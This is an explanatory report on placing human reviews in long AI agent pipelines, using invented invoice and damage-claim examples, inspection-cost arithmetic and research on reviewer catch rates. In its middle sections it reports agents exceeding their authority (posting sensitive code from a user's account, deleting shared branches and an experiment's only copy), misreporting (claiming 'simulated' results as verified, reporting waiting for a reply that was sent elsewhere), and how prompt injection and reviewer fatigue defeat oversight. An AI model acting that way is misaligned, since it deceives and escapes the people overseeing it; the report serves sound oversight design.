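# Where to place human review in a long automated pipeline

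## The decision: many automated steps, few human reviews

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as opening files, running commands, filling in forms and sending messages. It uses each result to help choose the next action. One agent, or several working together, can take dozens or hundreds of actions without human involvement. In this report, such a task is a pipeline, each action is a step, and one pass from start to finish is a run. The people responsible for the result can usually check only some of the steps, so they have to choose which ones. Factory inspectors, auditors and customs officers have long faced a similar choice.

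### A pipeline of a hundred steps

Suppose a wholesaler uses an agent to settle its suppliers' invoices, and tells it to pay what the company owes one supplier for November and query anything that does not match. The agent opens the shared mailbox, downloads the invoices and copies out the amounts. It looks up the purchase orders and the warehouse's delivery records and checks the invoices against them line by line. If an invoice charges for forty crates but the warehouse logged thirty-eight, the agent works out the difference and drafts a query. Then it writes the ledger entries, checks the supplier's bank details, sends the payment and emails the supplier a statement.

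Each run of this process takes 100 steps. The wholesaler can reverse 98 of them by restoring a file or correcting an entry, but it cannot take back the payment or the email. It makes 50 runs a day, or 5,000 steps. Its two clerks together have time for 50 careful reviews a day, which is the review budget. A review is one occasion on which a person examines a step, a plan or a series of steps.

Real pipelines can have similar proportions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of 98 actions in a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague where some code was. The agent renamed its account to the colleague's name, sent the question to somebody else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent.

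A staff of two cannot read everything the agent writes. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent Claude Code, found that one instruction set off around 10 actions on average, sometimes over 100, and that each turn produced about 2,400 words of output. If invoices generate text at the same rate as code, the wholesaler's agent writes about 24,000 words per run and 1.2 million a day. Reading that much at 240 words a minute would take 83 hours, not counting the time needed to check it against the invoices. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them, and that people who must approve one prompt after another stop looking closely.

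Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found some form of human involvement in 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. It suggests this is partly because approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

Software companies were the first to run short of reviewers, because programmers usually read each other's changes before merging them into the shared code. Anthropic merged about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day by September (Anthropic, 2026). Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted coding tools. Agents made coding more productive, but much of the gain never reached the firms' output because reviews took longer and more of the changes needed revision.

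Using AI for the reviewing as well does not obviously remove the problem. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found that those who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume. One of the strategies they rated most useful was directing reviewers' attention to the concerns that matter most, but this leaves open how to find those concerns.

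### What a small error rate does over a long run

A step that is almost always right sounds like a step that nobody needs to check. Suppose, though, that each step is right 99% of the time and that errors strike independently. The chance that all 100 steps of a run are right is then

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

or 37%. Nearly two runs in three contain at least one error. At 99.9% accuracy per step the figure is about 90%, so small gains per step matter a great deal over a long run.

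The arithmetic assumes that accuracy stays constant during a run and that the model never corrects itself. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), which uses the same formula, reports that neither assumption holds in practice. On *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests long chains of requests to software services, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single segments. If errors were independent, it would be expected to complete 35% of twenty-segment chains, but it completed 72.7%. Some of that gap comes from lenient grading, since the test checks only the end of a chain and the earlier parts that later ones depend on. The rest is plausibly real competence. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, treats independent compounding as a useful null model rather than a law, and reports that runs tend either to go fine or to go badly wrong.

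If 1% of the wholesaler's 5,000 daily steps contain a harmful error, it should expect 50 harmful errors a day, whether or not the errors are independent. Most take ten minutes of a clerk's time, but a few send money to the wrong place. Independent errors would affect about 32 of the 50 runs, whereas errors that cause further errors would be concentrated in fewer runs.

### Terms

| Term | Meaning | Example at the wholesaler |
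|---|---|---|
| Gate | A review that must end in approval before the next step runs | The payment waits until a clerk approves it |
| Audit | A review that takes place after the step has run | A clerk compares yesterday's ledger entry with the invoice |
| Checkpoint | A review at a set position in the pipeline, covering the work since the last one | After step 50, a clerk looks over all the matching so far |
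| Irreversible step | A step whose effects nobody can undo, or only at a cost close to the harm itself | The bank transfer |
| Risk score | A number, from rules or a model, meant to rank steps by how likely or how harmful an error is | A payment to newly changed bank details scores 9 out of 10; renaming a file scores 1 |
| Base rate | The share of all steps that contain a harmful error | 50 steps in 5,000, or 1% |
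| Catch rate | The share of harmful errors reaching a reviewer that the reviewer stops | Ten wrong payments reach a clerk, who stops seven: 70% |

A checkpoint is a gate if the pipeline waits for the reviewer, and an audit if the pipeline keeps running. Irreversible steps seem to be rare. In its autonomy study, Anthropic had its own model classify nearly a million agent actions, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, typically an email to a customer. The model also scored the actions' risk from 1 to 10. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4, and sending meeting reminders averaged 1.7.

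### Four ways to place the reviews

The wholesaler puts human review **before irreversible steps**, the payment and the email, so that a person can still stop them. Official guidance on human oversight often singles out such steps. The wholesaler has 100 of them a day, twice as many as its clerks can review.

A clerk can review the work **at set points**, for example by reading the agent's plan before the work begins or the completed matching after step 50. This is meant to catch a mistake before much other work depends on it. Everyone also knows in advance when a review is due.

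Reviews can be assigned **by risk score**. Software scores all 5,000 steps and sends the 50 highest to the clerks. The hope is that errors, or at least the expensive ones, are most common among high-scoring steps, so that each review is more likely than average to find one.

**Random selection** picks 50 of the day's steps for review, giving every step the same 1% chance. It reaches kinds of steps that nobody thought to worry about, and the errors reviewers find give an estimate of how common errors are across all steps.

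### Averted loss

To compare placements as different as these, one needs a common measure of what a review is worth. That measure is averted loss, the harm a review can be expected to prevent:

averted loss = chance of an error × catch rate × loss still preventable at that point

Suppose that 1% of the wholesaler's payments are wrong, that a wrong payment costs it $5,000 on average, and that a clerk catches 70% of the wrong payments they review. A gate before one payment then averts an average loss of 0.01 × 0.7 × $5,000 = $35. If the agent makes errors five times as often when naming a file, a clerk catches 90% of them, and each costs $10, reviewing that step averts an average loss of 0.05 × 0.9 × $10 = $0.45. When a review covers several steps, its averted loss is the sum over all the errors it might reveal.

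The chance of an error matters because reviewing sound work prevents nothing. At a base rate of 1%, 99 out of 100 reviews of ordinary steps will be of sound work. Placing reviews at steps with a 10% chance of error makes each review worth ten times as much, if the other two factors stay the same.

The catch rate is easy to forget because many plans for human oversight assume that reviewers will notice any error in front of them. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of when organisations can rely on agents, recalculated its results using different assumed success rates for human review. Lowering the rate from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases going to a person by 23 percentage points, to about 76%. At the 80% rate, 311 of the 496 deployment policies it examined sent every case to human review, which amounts to not deploying the agent. Both rates are assumptions, not measurements, but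 the results change greatly with a difference that few organisations would notice in their own staff.

How much loss a review can still prevent depends on when it happens. If the agent misreads an order number at step 12 and the mistake flows into a payment at step 97, a review at step 13 saves both the money and the 84 steps of work in between. A review just before the payment saves the money but not the work. By the next morning, the bank may be able to recall part of the transfer. If $500 of the $5,000 is still recoverable on average, the same clerk, with the same chance of catching the error, prevents $3.50 of loss instead of $35. Once the money can't be recovered, the last factor is zero, so a review can still establish what went wrong but can't prevent any of the loss.

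Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) use a closely related formula in *Risk Is Not Review Value*. They multiply the estimated chance that an AI's answer is wrong by how readily someone could correct it and by its impact, then divide by the resources the review takes. At the wholesaler, where the budget is a number of equal-length reviews, this divisor is always the same and doesn't affect the ranking. They tested the formula on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong by design, with a limit of 144 reviews. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by review value each reached about 40% of the wrong answers, close to the most that 144 reviews could reach. But the available evidence could correct about 102 of the errors found with the value ranking, compared with about 43 of those found with the risk ranking.

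So two review queues can find the same number of errors but differ greatly in how much good they do. The size of the gain is less certain, because fixed rules rather than human reviewers decided which errors counted as correctable. Ranking by value also left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because those tended to be harder to correct. Anyone mainly concerned about rare disasters would want to check closely how such a formula weighs impact.

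### Stopping an error and learning how often errors occur

Averted loss measures the benefit of catching the error under review. A review can also reveal information about errors that nobody is reviewing, so an audit may be worth doing even when it comes too late to prevent any harm.

Suppose the clerks spend their whole budget for twenty working days on random audits, examining 1,000 steps from finished runs. At a base rate of 1%, these steps contain about 10 harmful errors, and clerks who notice 70% of them will find about 7. Dividing 7 by 0.7 gives an estimate of 10 errors in 1,000 steps. The audits prevent little or no harm, because any wrong payments have already gone out. But they give the wholesaler a rough estimate of its error rate, based on only a few errors, and a fair chance of noticing if that rate tripled after a software update.

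Fifty gates a day in front of payments, by contrast, stop wrong transfers and show how often payments go wrong, but the clerks learn nothing from them about the ledger entries or the emails. Reviews of the riskiest steps are similarly limited. Seven errors among 1,000 steps selected by a risk score don't reliably indicate how many errors are in the other 99% of steps, because those 1,000 were selected for being unlike the rest.

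One review can both stop an error and help measure the error rate, for instance when payments are chosen at random to wait for approval. Stopping an error prevents a loss immediately, whereas learning the error rate prevents losses only in later runs, and only if somebody acts on it by repairing the agent, pausing the pipeline or moving the gates.

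## Mapping where errors start and where they do harm

How much loss a review prevents depends on the kind of step, so the mapping starts with a list of the kinds in the pipeline. For each kind, someone has to estimate how often it goes wrong, how easily anyone would notice, how much harm an error would do, and the last point at which a person could stop it. A table with one row per kind is enough, since estimating every individual step would take longer than doing the reviews.

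### A table of steps

Suppose the wholesaler starts a second pipeline, for goods that customers report as damaged. This example is also invented, and its numbers stay fixed from here on. The agent handles 100 claims a day, each in one run of 40 steps. In 37 of the steps, it reads, calculates or writes internal records, all of which staff can undo. Each of these steps has a 0.5% chance of an error, which costs $100. The other three steps are irreversible, and each has a 1% chance of an error, which costs $5,000. Staff have time for 100 reviews a day, at $4 each, and they catch 60% of the errors they examine.

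| Kind of step | Steps per run | Chance of an error | How visible an error is | Cost of an error | Last point at which a person can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the claim and looking up the order | 15 | 0.5% | Low: a misread quantity looks like any other number | $100 | Before the agent uses the figure |
| Comparing documents and working out the refund | 12 | 0.5% | Medium: anyone who redoes the sum will see it | $100 | Before the claim closes |
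| Writing internal records | 10 | 0.5% | High: the stock count won't match | $100 | Before the month's accounts close |
| Paying the refund | 1 | 1% | Low: few customers report an overpayment | $5,000 | Just before the transfer |
| Sending the settlement letter | 1 | 1% | High, but only once the customer reads it | $5,000 | Just before it goes out |
| Telling the warehouse to destroy the goods | 1 | 1% | Low: nobody can inspect goods that no longer exist | $5,000 | Just before the order goes out |

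The expected daily loss, with no reviews at all, is

reversible steps: 100 × 37 × 0.005 × $100 = $1,850

irreversible steps: 100 × 3 × 0.01 × $5,000 = $15,000

The reversible steps produce 18.5 of the 21.5 errors the company should expect each day, but only 11% of the loss. The refund row includes every wrong refund, whichever step caused it, so the $100 covers only the work of correcting the reversible step itself.

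Visibility is probably the hardest column to guess, because it depends on the type of work. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that software suits agents well because programs can check the output and errors surface quickly. Legal work needs a qualified person to judge it, and a long-range plan has no right answer to compare it with. Most step-by-step measurements of agents come from software, so errors in a claims office may well take longer to surface than those measurements indicate.

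### The distance between an error and its harm

Even in software, errors can stay hidden for a long time. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed runs of coding agents with a median length of 27 steps. They marked when the agent made the error that decided the outcome, when it could no longer recover, and when the first sign of trouble became visible. The medians were step 7 for the deciding error, about step 12 for the point of no recovery, and about step 16 for the first visible sign.

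The gap between steps 7 and 12 overstates the chance of rescue. Within individual runs, the median gap between the deciding error and the point of no recovery was one step, although 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. "No recovery" means only that the agent didn't recover, so a person might have saved some runs after that point.

In one run, the agent tried at step 2 to move into the project's folder. The command failed without printing an error, so the agent assumed it had worked. It built an entire website in the wrong folder, and nothing looked wrong until step 23, when the program that saves the work reported no project there.

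Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 95 failed runs, most of them from systems in which several agents answered questions together. The fault typically entered 18% of the way through a run, and the failure appeared another 67% of the run later. In a 40-step claim, that would be roughly steps 7 and 34. In 37 of the 88 runs where people had already marked a decisive step, the fault began before that step, usually because the wrong assumption was already in the plan. A language model did the new annotation, and the researchers reported no human check of it. None of the failures had effects outside the agents' own systems, so the study is better evidence of when errors start than of when they do harm.

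In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure appeared, but the agents acted on it in only seven. One agent assigned to check others' work noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the results as verified. A person comparing that claim with its source would have had a fair chance of noticing the discrepancy.

An agent can also do harm in a run that is scored as successful. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, examined 2,518 runs in software engineering, terminal work and science. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment, and the benchmark still counted the task as solved. The researchers found 65 unsafe actions, none of them necessary for the task and 75% of them irreversible. In 84.1% of the failed software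 and terminal runs, the last step looked correct.

A company that filled in its table from error messages would put many errors in the wrong rows. The largest group of mistakes in this study were faulty actions, such as invalid or repeated commands, but only 35% of those were new errors. The rest followed from something earlier. Among reasoning errors, 69% were new. Zhao and colleagues likewise attribute 31% of deciding errors to an assumption the agent never checked.

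### Whether one error leads to others

Errors tend to cluster. Rahman and colleagues found that after a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in terminal work. After a wrong step, those rates rose to 40.4% and 58.1%. At these higher rates, a streak of errors lasts an average of 1 / (1 − 0.404) ≈ 1.7 steps in software engineering and about 2.4 in terminal work.

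These figures don't prove that one error causes the next, because hard tasks would produce clusters of errors even if no mistake affected any later step. But agents do seem to build on their own mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* estimates that this happened in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on the simulated shopping site WebShop and 48% on the simulated household tasks of ALFWorld. The estimates come from reading descriptions of failures, and judging whether a step in such tasks was correct is partly subjective.

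The cause may not matter much for deciding where to look next. If the 40% figure held for the claims pipeline, a reviewer who found one wrong step could expect the next review to avert 0.4 × 0.6 × $100 = $24, even on a reversible step. The 0.5% in the table is an average, so it is far too low for steps near a known error.

Many errors do no lasting damage. In 71% of the successful runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent recovered from at least one error. Recovery depends heavily on feedback. After a first mistake, the agents in the study by Rahman and colleagues still solved 72% of software tasks, where failing tests expose errors, but only 19% of terminal tasks. The error column should count only errors that persist long enough to do harm, because counting every error would exaggerate the value of reviewing steps where the agent usually corrects its mistakes.

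### Tracing a failure to its step

One way to estimate error rates is to collect failed runs and work out where each one went wrong. People can do this fairly consistently but slowly, and software has been much less accurate. Rahman and colleagues tested six large models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the best found the first mistake in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed terminal runs. Newer models may do better. A much smaller model, trained on runs in which people had marked the errors, did better than the large ones. *FALAT* (2026), a method built for tracing failures, identified the exact step where the error occurred in 46.0% of runs by automatically generated teams of agents and 29.1% of runs by hand-built systems.

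Some failures don't start at a single step. In about 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues examined, the problem built up gradually. Other failures start outside the agents. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 runs of a hand-built system, the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. The public labels listed another agent as the cause of 21 of these failures.

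Collecting more outcomes may not help much with early steps. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) models a chain in which each step blurs the difference between good and bad earlier work. It proves that the information the final result carries about a step shrinks exponentially with the number of steps after it. If 85% of the signal survives each step, about 0.15% is left after 40 steps. The wholesaler could know exactly how many claims ended badly and still not know how often the agent misreads a claim form. To find out, it would have to check a sample of forms against what the agent recorded.

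### When agents exceed their authority

So far, an error has mostly meant doing the task badly. Agents can also do the task well and take an action that nobody allowed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

- Overeager behaviour: the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a password it happens to find.
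- Honest mistakes: the agent misjudges how much an action will affect, for example by deleting a shared file that it takes for its own.
- Prompt injection: instructions planted in a file, web page or other material redirect the agent.
- A misaligned model: the agent pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic reported that it did not see this in practice at the time.

In Anthropic's incident log, one agent deleted shared branches of code after misinterpreting an instruction, and another tried to alter the structure of a live database. The company attributes both incidents to overeagerness.

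These causes can enter the claims pipeline at different points. A planted instruction would arrive when the agent reads a customer's letter, perhaps 30 steps before it leads to a payment. An overeager agent might add a goodwill payment to the refund, so the error and the harm occur in the same step. Reviewing the letter would not prevent the goodwill payment, but a gate before the refund could stop either payment.

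In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents exceed their authority. They ran four models on 286 tasks under various settings, for 6,864 runs, and left the forbidden actions technically possible. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model and its setup. The rate among completed runs was 19.1%, so finishing a task was no evidence that the agent had stayed within its authority. In one task, the user asked for help with a programming error and allowed the agent to consult a forum. The agent posted a message there from the user's account, including sensitive code, and then reported the correct fix.

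The researchers built the tasks from 44 documented cases in which agents had overstepped, and the tasks are short, so 19.2% is unsuitable as the error rate for ordinary work in a step table. But they counted only the forbidden actions they had specified in advance, so they may have missed others.

The comparisons within the study are more useful. Agents overstepped about as often when the action would cause direct harm (17.9%) as when it wouldn't (20.8%), so there is little reason to assume they take more care at steps where mistakes do more harm. Zhang and colleagues also found more overstepping under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious instructions (17.6%), so a company that watched only for attacks would miss many cases. Agents overstepped less often in runs where they consulted the user before finishing (14.0% against 21.6%), but the study did not test whether consulting the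 user caused the difference.

### When a review is worth its cost

Once the table has numbers in it, a rule from factory inspection indicates which rows justify a review. W. Edwards Deming, an American specialist in quality control, proposed it for parts arriving from suppliers. As Michel Baudin's blog (2017) describes it, the factory divides the cost of inspecting one piece by the cost of accepting a defective one. It pays to inspect every piece if the share of defective pieces is higher than this ratio, and none if it is lower.

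SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* lists the rule's conditions. The rule covers one type of part at a time, and replacements must be available. The factory must also test the finished product before it leaves, and a defective part must always make the product fail. Agent pipelines often lack a reliable final test, as in the runs that ended on a correct-looking step. The loss in the table must therefore include harm that only the customer discovers.

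Deming's rule also takes for granted that the inspector finds every defect. Allowing for reviewers who miss some, it becomes: review a kind of step if

error chance × catch rate × loss > cost of a review.

The left-hand side is the averted loss. In the claims pipeline, it is 0.005 × 0.6 × $100 = $0.30 for a reversible step and 0.01 × 0.6 × $5,000 = $30 for an irreversible one. A review costs $4, so it loses $3.70 on the first and gains $26 on the second.

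Rearranging the rule gives the chance of error at which a review breaks even. For reversible steps that is 4 / (0.6 × 100), or 6.7%, about 13 times the assumed rate. For irreversible steps it is 0.13%, less than a seventh of the assumed rate. The estimates would have to be badly wrong to change either answer, which is reassuring because errors are hard to trace.

The answer depends much more on where the table places the loss. Suppose half of the wrong refunds begin when the agent misreads the number of damaged crates on the claim form. That reading step then has a 0.5% chance of leading to a $5,000 loss. A review that catches 60% of those errors before the refund goes out averts an average of $15 in losses and costs $4, so it is well worth doing even though the step itself is reversible.

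### Why the best plan is often all or nothing

Deming's rule never recommends inspecting half the parts. To see why, suppose a kind of step occurs *n* times a day and staff review *x* of them. Let *p* be the error chance, *c* the catch rate, *L* the loss from an error and *k* the cost of a review. The total daily cost, including the loss that remains, is

kx + pL(n − cx) = npL + (k − pcL)x.

Every additional review changes the total by the same amount, k − pcL. If that amount is negative, as it is for irreversible steps, each review saves money and the company should review all 300 a day. If it is positive, every review loses money.

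Lindsay and Bishop's *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort* (1964) extended this reasoning to production lines with several stages, where it is less obvious because inspecting early changes what reaches the later stages. The paper showed that the cheapest plan still lies at an extreme point, which in the simplest case means inspecting either every item or none at each stage. Planners therefore need to compare only a limited set of plans.

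*A survey of inspection strategy and sensor distribution studies* (Mandroli, Shrivastava and Ding, 2006) covers the literature after Raz's 1986 survey. Many of the models it lists assume perfect inspection, while others allow inspectors to miss defects or reject good items. The survey also notes that inspecting earlier costs more but wastes less work than inspecting only finished products, which are expensive to scrap.

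The all-or-nothing result doesn't hold when the review budget is fixed. The claims pipeline has 300 irreversible steps a day that are worth reviewing, but staff can review only 100. If all reviews cost the same, the company should start with the kind of step where each review averts the most loss, then work down until the reviews run out. It may review the last kind only in part. The inspection literature treats this as a separate problem, and *Shortest Route Models for the Allocation of Inspection Effort* has one model for unlimited inspection and another for limited inspection. In the example, a review of any of the three irreversible steps averts $30 in losses, so the rule doesn't favour one over another.

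Reviewer fatigue can make it a mistake to review every irreversible step, even with an unlimited budget. Suppose each extra review in a day lowers the catch rate for all that day's reviews by 0.1 percentage points, starting from 60%. Reviewing *x* irreversible steps then averts 50*x*(0.6 − 0.001*x*) dollars of harm. The gain from one more review falls steadily and drops below the $4 cost at 260 reviews. Reviewing all 300 steps would leave the company $80 a day worse off than stopping at 260, because the last 40 reviews lower the catch rate for the other 260.

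An all-or-nothing plan can also go out of date without anyone noticing. If the error chance on reversible steps rose from 0.5% to 8%, reviewing them would become worthwhile, but nobody would be checking them. Mandroli and colleagues note that research on inspecting at the lowest cost and research on diagnosing the causes of defects developed with little overlap. The break-even rule belongs to the research on cost, and using it requires already knowing the error rates.

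## Measuring how much a reviewer catches

In the claims pipeline, staff catch 60% of the errors they examine, regardless of the step or how long they have been reviewing. Real reviewers catch a smaller share of errors when the agent is consistent, when they have been reviewing for a long time, and when errors are rare. The placement of reviews affects all of these conditions, so a company can't measure the catch rate once and apply it everywhere.

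### Complacency and fading attention

People tend to stop watching a machine that behaves consistently, especially if they have something else to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested this in two experiments with 40 people on a simple flight simulator. Over four half-hour sessions, participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored the gauges for faults. Participants were supposed to catch any faults the software missed. For some people the software caught a constant share of the faults, and for others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant software noticed far fewer of its failures than the other group did.

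*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the first of these experiments, with 24 adults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults, of which the software caught 14 at its better setting and nine at its worse one. After the fourth block, people whose software switched between the settings caught more than 80% of the faults it missed. The catch rate stayed low for people whose software kept to one setting, and which setting they had made no significant difference. Whether the setting changed therefore seems to have mattered more than how many faults the software caught. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the people who had had a constant setting improved but didn't catch up with the others.

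Even the better setting is much less reliable than an agent that gets 99% of its steps right, so the figures don't apply directly to agents. The effect of competing tasks may apply more closely. Participants detected failures very efficiently when monitoring the gauges was their only task. Parasuraman and Manzey's later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), likewise found complacency where several tasks compete for a person's attention. A clerk who approves refunds between phone calls would probably catch more errors in an hour set aside for reviewing.

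Attention also fades with time. In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step around a blank clock face for two hours and report the rare double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites Mackworth among several researchers who found that people get worse at spotting rare, unpredictable signals the longer they work.

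Mackworth's result applies only partly to reviewing, because a double jump is over in a moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that X-ray images stay in view until the expert moves on. An agent's request to pay a refund does too, so a reviewer whose mind has drifted can read it again. Mackworth's result is still a good reason to check whether reviewers get worse during the day, but it is a poor basis for estimating how quickly that happens.

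### Missing errors because they are rare

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for targets in pictures resembling airport X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) report these figures in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* and found a similar pattern among young adults searching for pictures of tools, who missed 10% of targets that appeared in half the pictures and 31% of those that appeared in one picture in 50.

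Fleck and Mitroff let another group press a key to reverse their previous answer. This group missed only 10% of the rare targets, so many of the original misses must have come from people who saw the target but had already pressed "absent" out of habit. An office could easily do the same by holding each approved refund for a minute so that the clerk can cancel it.

Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the rarity of tumours explained misses in radiology, where doctors spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe later tested this in a working hospital (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, 2013). Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists, so that about 1% of all cases were cancers. The radiologists missed 30% of the known cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 cases in a single session,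 where half were cancers, and missed 12%. The second reading took place in a laboratory, so rarity wasn't the only difference. But doctors would presumably try harder with what they believe are real patients, which would lower the miss rate in the hospital.

Very rare targets may be harder still. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looking for 78 illegal items spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. It is less clear why people miss rare items. They may stop searching too early, but Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), who studied 60 people, attribute the misses to drifting attention in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

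Reviewers therefore tend to catch a larger share of errors where errors are more common. At the radiologists' catch rates, 100 reviews would stop an average of 0.7 errors if 1% of the reviewed steps contained errors, and 44 if half did. That is 63 times as many, of which a factor of 50 comes from the larger number of errors and the rest from the higher catch rate. A risk score that sends more errors to reviewers may be worth more than an estimate with a constant catch rate suggests, and random audits may be worth less.

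### Approving an agent's commands

Claude Code can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. Its auto mode replaces most of those prompts with an automated check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the two in a study of 1,053 testers hired through a research vendor.

The testers did coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran. Testers stopped the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

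| | Tester stopped the command | Tester approved the command |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 |

People caught about 15% of the commands that the check blocked and 5% of those it allowed. If the same people had reviewed every command, they and the check would have stopped 943, compared with 937 for the check alone. Six is a small number to draw conclusions from, but the result gives little support to the idea that people reliably notice what software misses.

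People stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is a plausible explanation, but if testers who clicked quickly also got through more prompts, some of the drop may be because they made up more of the group that reached the fiftieth prompt.

With so many testers, chance alone would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The figure is much less certain to apply elsewhere. The testers had no code of their own at stake, and a developer whose database was in danger might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The study also tested only one kind of error, an openly dangerous command, which is what Anthropic designed its check to block. The results for both the testers and the check may not apply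 to other errors, such as a refund with two digits swapped.

Anthropic also sells the product that contains the check, and published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that people who must constantly approve actions stop paying attention. He also notes that 11% of the commands would still have got past the check, and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about planted instructions.

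A reviewer who opens the file should catch more than a tester glancing at a prompt, so the claims office shouldn't simply replace its 60% with 13.6%. But a drop that large could change its decisions. At a 60% catch rate, a gate before an irreversible step averts $30 in losses and costs $4. At 13.6% it averts $6.80, which still covers the cost. At 5% it averts $2.50, which doesn't.

### Checking an agent's finished work

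People reviewing a finished task have more evidence than people reviewing a single command, but they also have more to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies run at Microsoft Research with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser and displays its steps and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

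In the first study, participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a youth ticket price it couldn't find. Only three people noticed, and none of them got the correct answer.

The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants caught the error 39% of the time with a flowchart of the process and 65% of the time with a list of requirements and assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between displays. Several participants said they had accepted a wrong answer because the steps leading to it looked reasonable.

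For the third study, the researchers built a display organized around the requirements and assumptions, with links to the evidence for each, and compared it with the original display. Participants judged four answers with each display and aimed to spend no more than five minutes per answer. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
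| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The accuracy gain is two judgements out of 48, and the uncertainty is wide enough to include a moderate loss or a large gain. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new display didn't raise the catch rate. Accuracy rose because participants rejected fewer correct answers.

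These were favourable conditions for a reviewer. Errors were common, and participants had no other task and spent about four minutes on each answer. They still caught only 54% of the errors, although the study included so few wrong answers that the true rate could easily be 40% or 70%. The new display saved time, which would let staff do more reviews. But a company that judged the display by its reviewers' confidence would have concluded that they were also catching more errors.

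### How fatigue could make more review less safe

In the earlier fatigue example, the claims office did better with 260 reviews a day than with 300. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models the same effect with a steeper decline. An automated guard gives 125 agent actions a risk score, lets the low-scoring ones run and sends the rest to a person. The person catches every dangerous action until they reach their capacity *C*. After that, the catch rate falls by two percentage points per review until it reaches 20%:

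catch rate at review *n* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

With a capacity of 25, for example, the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan then varied the share of actions sent to the reviewer.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send to a person | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if a person reviews everything |
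|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

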